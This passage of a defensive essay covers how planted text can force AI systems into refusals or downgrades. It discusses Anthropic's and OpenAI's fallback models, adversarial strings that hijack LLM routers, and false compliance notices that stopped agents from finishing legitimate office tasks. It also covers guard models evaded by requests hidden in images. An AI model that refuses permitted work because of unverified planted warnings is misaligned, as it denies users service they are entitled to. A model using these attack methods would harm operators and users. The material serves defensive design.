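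Anthropic's concern about probing is reasonable, because a visible switch tells an attacker immediately whether a text works as a trigger. But hiding the switch only slows down the attacker, who could still ask questions with known answers and watch for a drop in quality. Hiding it harms legitimate users much more. If a file from a stranger had set off the hidden safeguard, the furniture shop's programmers would have received worse code with no reason to suspect the file. With a visible fallback, they at least know that something triggered a classifier and can start looking for it.

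Anthropic reversed only its decision to keep the downgrades secret. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company would continue to downgrade some of these requests, partly to protect the United States' lead in AI chips and software. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

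### OpenAI's rerouting of cybersecurity requests

OpenAI had faced similar complaints four months earlier. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and as a precaution treated it as its first model with a high level of cybersecurity capability. Because of that classification, it sent some high-risk requests to less capable models, among other measures.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first detects whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a guard model checks whether the content is harmful or high-risk. OpenAI tuned the system to miss as few dangerous requests as possible and accepted that it would sometimes block low-risk work.

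The system card reports the guard model's recall (the share of dangerous content it caught) and precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) on a deliberately difficult set of examples.

| What the guard model judged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The assistant's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four alarms about responses were therefore wrong. The share in normal use may be quite different, because OpenAI filled the test with borderline cases and with jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms also weaken security, since they add to the work of automated and human reviewers and can delay the discovery of real attackers. An outsider could lengthen that delay by causing more false alarms, as in the furniture shop's queue of flagged conversations.

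The system card doesn't name the model that received the flagged requests, but Vaughan (2026) identifies it as GPT-5.2 in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a programmer's guide to the product. According to Vaughan, the product displayed a notice, and the record of each response included the model's name. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute every request from the account until the restriction expired or the user joined its verified-access programme.

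At least one user said that no notice appeared. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on Hacker News, a paying customer described working with GPT-5.3-Codex on 12 February until it suddenly became slower and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The switch happened again later, although the customer had already completed OpenAI's verification. In another thread, posted by usefulposter, a commenter wrote that a bug had made OpenAI wrongly flag some users and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it.

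Ordinary defensive work could trigger flags too. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, August 2026) lists examples such as checking how a program stores its passwords and keys, assessing a known flaw in a component, and writing a tool that tests software with unexpected input. Programmers who maintain a shop's website do these jobs routinely.

By GPT-5.6, OpenAI relied more on delaying requests than on switching models automatically. According to OpenAI's help pages, a flagged request in Codex, its coding agent, waits for an additional safety check, and the same model continues if the answer passes. The user can instead retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use this check. OpenAI says the safety check will not switch models without telling the user.

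Many flagged requests in a short time can lead to checks on everything the account sends to the more capable GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. The checks are temporary, but new suspicious activity can extend them. OpenAI planned to share them between Codex and ChatGPT, so activity in one could slow down responses in the other. In effect, users face delays instead of lower-quality responses, and can choose whether to accept lower quality to avoid the wait.

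Developers who use the API face a stricter measure. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers GPT-5.6 Cyber and the newer GPT-6 Cyber, says OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to these models if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. Requests then return an error. Developers can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

How many people lose access depends on how the developer identifies its users. Suppose a software company offers a security assistant to 500 customers through one OpenAI account. If the company sends a separate identifier for each customer, OpenAI can restrict only the customer responsible, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, OpenAI may cut off the whole company, so one careless or malicious customer could deny the assistant to the other 499.

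### Could an outsider force the switch on someone else?

None of these accounts describes an outsider deliberately forcing a user onto a weaker model. The Fable users who complained had asked their own questions, and the Codex customers blamed OpenAI's classifiers or a bug. The closest evidence is Anthropic's warning that text the user didn't type, such as a file or search result, can trigger a fallback. This shows that the route exists, but not how reliably an attacker could use it or whether anyone has tried.

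The attacker would often gain little. If a planted review moved the furniture shop's assistant from Fable to Opus, customers would still get competent answers about bookcases. A competitor who wanted to disrupt the assistant would do better to cause a refusal. The switch would matter more in long or difficult work, where the weaker model might fail.

Malware analysis is a more plausible target. Text about weapons in a malicious package can make Claude refuse to inspect it, as Cohen's test showed in June. With a fallback, an Opus model might inspect the package instead, which is clearly better than recording a refusal as a clean result. But the attacker has then replaced the strongest available model with a weaker one, and Opus might miss well-hidden malware that Fable would catch. Opus may also refuse the file. A scanner should therefore record which model gave each verdict and treat a clean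 result from the fallback model with more caution.

### Routers that save money

Many companies also switch between models for reasons unrelated to safety. A router decides which of several models answers a request. Powerful models cost more to run, and many questions don't need one, so the router sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model.

A simple router gives each request q a score, s(q), which estimates how much the answer would benefit from the expensive model. It then compares the score with a threshold, t:

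- If s(q) ≥ t, the expensive model answers.
- If s(q) < t, the cheap model answers.

Suppose the furniture shop receives 10,000 questions a day. The expensive model costs 2 cents per answer and the cheap one 0.1 cents. If the router sends 20 per cent of questions to the expensive model, the shop pays $40 for those and $8 for the rest, or $48 a day. Sending everything to the expensive model would cost $200.

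The score comes from a learned model, so an attacker can search for text that changes it, as with any other classifier. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2025) describes short strings that made routers choose the expensive model when added to a question. The same string worked on many different questions.

Their attack therefore moved requests to a better model than the operator meant to pay for. In the shop's case, a customer who used such a string on every question would cost it twenty times as much per answer. The customer would not receive worse service, so this is neither a forced restriction nor a forced downgrade.

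A perplexity check is an obvious defence, as it was against the jamming documents, but Shafran and colleagues showed that an attacker can search for strings that look natural enough to pass it.

Success in pushing requests up to the expensive model doesn't show that an outsider could push another person's requests down to a weaker one. For a forced downgrade, a question that needs the expensive model would have to score below the threshold. Someone other than the user would also have to supply the text that lowers the score, for example by altering a prompt template or planting a document that the router receives. Many routers may receive only the user's question, in which case a planted document could not affect them.

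*RerouteGuard* (2026) covers attacks that push requests onto stronger models as well as weaker ones. It separates them into attacks that raise costs, lower answer quality or weaken safety. If the models behind a router have different safeguards, an attacker could steer a request to a less protected one. The proposed defence screens requests for signs of manipulation before the router acts on them, and it detected existing attacks with high accuracy in the paper's tests.

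The shop also needs a rule for the requests such a filter flags. If the shop blocks them, an attacker who can trigger the filter can deny service to customers. If it sends them all to the cheap model, the attacker gets the downgrade without fooling the router. Sending them to the expensive model protects quality but lets customers get free upgrades by triggering the filter. The shop could instead ignore the router's score for flagged requests and choose a model based on something the text can't change, such as the account type or the page where the customer opened the chat.

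## Designing reduced modes that resist manipulation

An attacker can always write text that looks dangerous, and a safety mode that ignored such text would also ignore real danger. Designers therefore can't remove every trigger, but they can limit how much service and protection are lost when the mode is triggered. They can set these limits in each of the five parts of a safety mode: the evidence, the trigger rule, the transition, the reduced state and the recovery.

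### What a wrongful block costs

The trigger rule trades missed harm against lost service. A simple model adds up the two costs:

cost per request = p(1 − t)H + (1 − p)fD

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, t is the detection rate (the share of harmful requests that the check catches), and f is the false-positive rate. H is the harm from missing a harmful request, and D is the harm from wrongly blocking a harmless one.

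A forced restriction raises the second term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the furniture shop's assistant receives 10,000 harmless requests and f is 0.5 per cent, so the check blocks 50 of them. A competitor then plants reviews that reach 1 per cent of the requests and trigger the check every time. The check now blocks those 100 requests and 0.5 per cent of the other 9,900, about 150 in total. If each block lasts for 20 requests and the blocks don't overlap, the shop loses about 3,000 requests.

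The planted reviews tripled the losses, and the length of the blocks then multiplied them by 20. If a is the share of harmless requests that carry a working trigger and L is the number of requests that each block affects, the share of harmless requests lost is roughly

L × (a + (1 − a)f)

The attacker controls a, but the designer controls L.

A more accurate classifier lowers f, which helps much more on an ordinary day than during an attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for its predecessor. Even if every flag were a mistake, the new system would block only 5 of the shop's 10,000 requests instead of 38. If the planted reviews triggered both systems every time, the totals would be 105 and 138, so the better classifier would reduce blocked requests by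 only about a quarter. The researchers spent more than 1,700 hours testing the new system against jailbreaks, but did not test it against planted triggers.

Under this model, a check is worth running when ptH is greater than (1 − p)fD. *What Can Be Enforced?* measured an 85 per cent detection rate and a 9 per cent false-positive rate for Llama Guard 3. At those rates, and with 1 per cent of requests harmful, the check is worth running only if a miss does at least 10.5 times as much harm as a wrongful block. At the paper's rates for prompt injections against agents, the threshold is about 18 times.

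An attacker can exploit this calculation. Suppose a miss costs the shop 20 times as much as a wrongful block, so the check is worth running at a false-positive rate of 9 per cent. If planted text raises the rate to 18 per cent, the required ratio rises to 21, and the shop would save money by turning the check off. If it did, the forced restriction would become a forced downgrade. Before changing the trigger rule, the shop should check whether a few pieces of planted text caused most of the new blocks and, if so, remove them.

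### Finding out who wrote the flagged text

The shop can only do that if it knows where each text came from. If its screening program reads the customer's message, the order record and the reviews separately, the shop can remove a flagged review instead of stopping the conversation.

Some warnings need more than a source label because the assistant has to decide whether they are true, which it can do by checking a source that the attacker doesn't control. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested this with AI agents doing simulated office work. Xiao planted a false notice that a document was under a compliance hold, while the official records still showed it as approved. The right response was to finish the task, after checking the records if necessary.

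Telling the agents to put caution first made the attack more effective. Across 51 tasks, the share that the false notice stopped rose from 9.8 to 86.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 21.6 to 64.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 27.5 to 41.2 per cent for GPT-5.4.

Xiao then told the agents to verify a warning before acting on it, and labelled each record with how much they could trust its source. The table shows how often the agents completed tasks that contained the false notice, in 15 document-analysis tasks and 16 publishing tasks.

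| Tasks | Model | Ordinary instructions | Caution first | Verify first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document analysis | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| Document analysis | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Document analysis | Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Publishing | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| Publishing | GPT-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Publishing | Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

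Verification always did better than caution, but its advantage over ordinary instructions was small and inconsistent. In the publishing tasks, two of the three models did worse with verification than with ordinary instructions. The study is therefore stronger evidence against general instructions to be cautious than for verification.

The test was also easier for the agents than a real attack in some ways. Xiao supplied the trust labels, and the false notice included a statement that it was unverified, which a real attacker would probably leave out. But forged labels made little difference in document analysis, where the agents stopped in at most 20 per cent of tasks. When Xiao changed the official records to show a hold, the agents correctly stopped in at least 93 per cent. An attacker who can edit the trusted records can therefore defeat this defence.

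In the shop, a planted review might claim that a bookcase is under a safety recall and that nobody may discuss it. The assistant could check the shop's recall list, which reviewers can't edit. If the bookcase isn't on the list, the assistant could answer the customer's question and send the review to the staff, in case it came from another customer who noticed a real fault before the shop did.

The assistant could also limit the influence of any single document. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, divide retrieved passages into separate groups, have a model answer from each group, and combine the answers. For some questions, they could prove a minimum answer quality even if an attacker who knew the defence planted a limited number of passages. They designed the method to stop wrong answers, so its use against forced refusals is by analogy.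 A planted review could make one group refuse while the others still answered. But the method could also discard the right answer, or a genuine recall notice, if only one document contained it.

### Authenticating and recording the switch

A system should authenticate any command that switches on a safety mode, as TLS 1.3 authenticates its downgrade marker. The shop's staff could pause the assistant from a control panel that requires a sign-in, but no phrase in a chat or review should be able to pause it.

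Signatures can't authenticate evidence of danger, because a threat against a driver is alarming no matter who sends it. The shop can still record every switch, including the check that fired, the passage that triggered it, the source of that passage, the scope of the restriction and the model that answered next. If the same review appears in 40 of 50 flagged conversations, the staff can find it in minutes, whereas the agent tom and its operator needed twelve hours.

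OpenAI recommends that developers keep audit logs when agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, and fail closed when nobody can review an action. Its API returns a specific error code when it limits a customer's access for cybersecurity reasons, so ordinary error monitoring can detect the restriction.

Even a complete log of refusals can miss some attacks. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) developed planted documents that exploit a model's safety training to make it give fluent answers with no useful information. The model never openly refuses, so the log records nothing. The shop might notice such an attack by tracking how often customers repeat a question or ask to speak to a person.

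### Restricting as little as possible

A restriction should first apply only to the smallest unit that contains the danger. When a review triggers the check, the assistant can drop the review and try again. If the customer's own message triggers the check, the assistant can refuse that message and still answer the next one. The shop would pause the conversation or restrict the account only if these narrower measures failed. In the illustration above, blocking single requests would reduce the losses from about 3,000 to 150.

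Narrow restrictions also give a real attacker more attempts. Someone looking for a gap in the filter would get five tries per account if the shop suspended accounts after five flagged messages, but unlimited tries if it only refused individual messages. The shop could slow down accounts that send many flagged messages, as login services do after wrong passwords, but count only text the customer wrote. Otherwise, a stranger's reviews could get a customer's account slowed down.

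That rule has a loophole too, because a customer can put a harmful request in a file and claim that someone else wrote it. So the shop should consider a text's source when deciding whom to restrict, but still check what the assistant writes and does.

### Keeping some service and enough protection

A reduced state should keep whatever service doesn't depend on the suspicious text. The shop's website can still show opening hours and delivery dates from its own database while the assistant is unavailable. AuthGuard-R applies the same idea to robots by approving a few emergency actions in advance.

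The reduced state also needs a minimum level of protection. Modern browsers, for example, refuse to use the oldest versions of TLS, even if a website won't load without them. In the shop, employees who take over a conversation should follow the same refund rules as the assistant, however long the queue is.

A system can also send a flagged request to a more accurate check before restricting it. Cunningham and colleagues built a system in which one classifier reads every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a second, which is more accurate but uses more compute. In one version, about 10 per cent of traffic went to the second classifier, and the first used about 77 per cent of the total compute. Those figures imply that an attacker who got every conversation escalated would roughly triple the compute needed for checking. Customers would still get answers as long as the second classifier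 recognised their requests as harmless. However, planted text about a truly forbidden subject could trigger both classifiers.

### What a guard model adds, and what wider coverage costs

An operator can't judge this minimum level of protection from the system's overall refusal rate, because it combines refusals by the guard model and the main model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted the two separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026). They put WildGuard, a text-only guard model, in front of two open models and sent harmful requests in batches of 100.

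| What the guard could read | Guard's share of all refusals |
|---|---|
| Only a harmless placeholder, with the request in a picture | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 99% |

The last setting can't occur in real use, because an attacker wouldn't send the guard an undisguised copy. A test with that setting would greatly overstate the guard's protection.

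WildGuard blocked none of the requests in pictures, so the result depended on the model behind it. InternVL3 refused 91 of 100 by itself. Pixtral gave harmful answers to 59 of 100 with the guard and 60 without it. Falling back from a model like InternVL3 to one like Pixtral would therefore remove most of the protection, even with the same guard. Operators should test each fallback model together with its guard.

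A guard that also reads pictures nearly closed this gap, reducing Pixtral's harmful answers from 60 to 2. But it also blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests in pictures, and 81 of 100 harmless ones from a deliberately difficult test set. The second figure is a worst case. The text-only guards had blocked none of these requests because they couldn't read pictures. Zhang, Guan and colleagues point out that such errors could let an attacker deny service. If the shop's new guard read photos, a competitor could plant a trigger in a review's photo as well as in its text.

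The guard's benefit depends on how many harmful answers the main model would give without it. On picture requests, the guard prevented 58 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests on Pixtral, but only 8 on InternVL3. If 1 per cent of picture requests are harmful and the guard blocks 11 per cent of harmless ones, it would be worth using on Pixtral if a harmful answer were more than about 19 times as bad as a wrongful block. On InternVL3, a harmful answer would have to be more than about 136 times as bad. The basic cost model doesn't capture this difference because it counts every undetected request as doing harm.

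### Recovery that the attacker can't undo

Recovery starts with removing the text that caused the switch. The shop's program should remove a flagged review from both the saved conversation and the collection the assistant searches, and keep a copy where staff can examine it but no model reads it automatically. It can keep the rest of the conversation so the customer doesn't have to explain the problem again.

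A time limit on the restriction helps when nobody is available to investigate. Repeated appearances of the same stored text shouldn't extend that limit. Otherwise an assistant that keeps fetching the same bad page could prolong its own restriction, as victims' computers did in Iran and Kazakhstan. But a dangerous person could wait for the limit to pass, so the system should check new requests normally after it lifts the restriction.

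Appeals matter most for long restrictions on accounts. If a business that normally sends 500 requests a week is wrongly restricted for the full seven days of OpenAI's limit, it loses as many requests as it would from 500 separate wrongful blocks. Customers must be able to reach the appeal process while their accounts are restricted, and the reviewer should see the flagged text and its source.

### Refused scans are unfinished scans

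Olejnik's advice to record a refused review as incomplete also applies to time-outs and empty replies. The script that inspects software packages for the shop should install a package only when a completed scan has found no problems.

An unfinished scan then goes to a different check, such as another company's model, a search for known malicious code or a test run on an isolated computer. Suppose the script scans 400 packages a week and fails to finish eight of them (2 per cent). If a second check resolves six, a person has to look at only the other two.

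An attacker could still add text about weapons to 100 harmless packages. If the second check resolved the same share, a person would have to read the remaining 25. The shop's programmers could handle urgent security updates first and leave the rest in the queue. The attack would cause delays, but they would be visible in the records.

### Why looser triggers are a poor defence

The simplest response to false positives is to make the trigger less sensitive. In an invented example, the shop raises its limit from 0.8 to 0.9, which lowers the detection rate from 95 to 85 per cent and the false-positive rate from 2 to 0.5 per cent. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the check now misses 15 of them instead of 5, and wrongly blocks about 50 harmless requests instead of 198. The change is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than about 15 wrongful blocks, which is hard to argue when a miss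 could mean an attack on a driver.

It also does little against attackers, because they can write text that scores 0.99. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried two jailbreak defences against such text, and both also made the safeguard worse at its normal job.

Instructions to discount unverified warnings can weaken protection too. Xiao placed confidential personal data in some documents to see whether the agents would disclose it. With the instruction to verify first, GPT-5.4 leaked data in three of the seven publishing tasks, up from two, and Gemini 3 Flash in one, down from four. Seven tasks are too few to show whether the instruction makes leaks more or less likely.

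Researchers have tested only some of the design rules, and usually against a different attack:

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Check warnings against trusted records | Tested on forced restrictions by Xiao, with mixed results |
| Send flagged requests to a better check | Tested on jailbreaks by Cunningham and colleagues |
| Answer from separate groups of documents | Tested on wrong answers by Xiang and colleagues |
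| Authenticate commands | Established in TLS, so an analogy for language models |
| Keep restrictions narrow and short | The cost model, and an analogy with account locks |
| Remove the flagged text before retrying | Anthropic's advice and the account by the agent tom |
| Treat refusals as unfinished scans | An inference from Cohen's malware test |
| Screen requests before a router chooses a model | Tested on known routing attacks in *RerouteGuard* |

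### Claims of authorisation

Another way to reduce wrongful blocks is to give trusted users looser limits. But users who simply tell the model that they have permission may be refused more often. Campbell and colleagues found in March 2026 that models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students mentioned their authorised role in the cyber-defence competition, compared with 11.6 per cent of other requests. Among requests containing terms such as "exploit", models refused 50.0 per cent of those that mentioned the role and 28.7 per cent of those that did not.

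The students may have mentioned their role more often when asking for something sensitive. To test this, the researchers removed the claims and resubmitted the same tasks. The refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent, so the claims themselves seem to have caused many of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may associate such claims with jailbreaks, in which attackers often pretend to be security researchers. The three models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

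A model has good reason to give little weight to a typed claim of permission, because anyone can type one. Proof of permission has to come from outside the conversation. But a claim this easy to make is also poor evidence of bad intent, so it shouldn't make a refusal more likely.

### Verified access

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer such proof through programmes for security professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the same request to find flaws in a program could come from someone who wants to fix them or to exploit them. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants must pass an identity check that includes government ID. They must also sign in with a physical security key.

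OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels. Blue is for defensive work, and Red is for authorised attacks that test the security of systems. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels, for defence, authorised attack testing, and the riskiest tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level with the US government.

In the cost model, verification is meant to lower p, the share of requests that are harmful. If 1 in 10,000 requests from verified users is harmful, instead of 1 in 100, Llama Guard 3's rates would justify a check only if a miss did more harm than about 1,060 wrongful blocks. A looser check could then be reasonable. But H, the harm from a miss, may also rise, because a criminal who steals a verified account gets more help from the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*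 (2026) acknowledges that reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misaligned models.

The same announcement shows that removing an outside check may change little if the model still refuses. On a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. Red access offers GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, which completed 95.0 per cent. Most of these requests concerned offensive techniques, so the test doesn't measure how much Blue access helps with ordinary defensive work.

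A basic weakness of verified access as a defence against forced restrictions is that it identifies the user but not the author of the planted text. Anthropic's programme also changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology safeguards could still stop a verified analyst from getting help with a malicious file that opens with text about biological weapons.

The programmes don't help most public-facing services either. OpenAI bars customers from using Daybreak in products that serve the public. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes an alternative in which approved partners use the models for a client without giving the client direct access. Anthropic accepts applications for some defensive products if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write prompts, which would exclude the furniture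 shop's assistant even if the shop sold security software.

Verified access can also fail when a team needs it. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that approved access disappeared overnight in August and that the verification page then showed the account as possibly ineligible. Anthropic limits the number of approved users per organisation at its two higher access levels. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. An intruder with an administrator's account could therefore cut off the whole security team by adding users.

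OpenAI leaves the reduced safeguards off by default on many of its products, and users turn them on when they need them. This limits what an attacker can do through a verified account that is being used to read ordinary web pages. Security teams also need to arrange access before an emergency, because Anthropic aims to decide on applications for defensive access within two days, and an intruder could do a lot of damage in that time.
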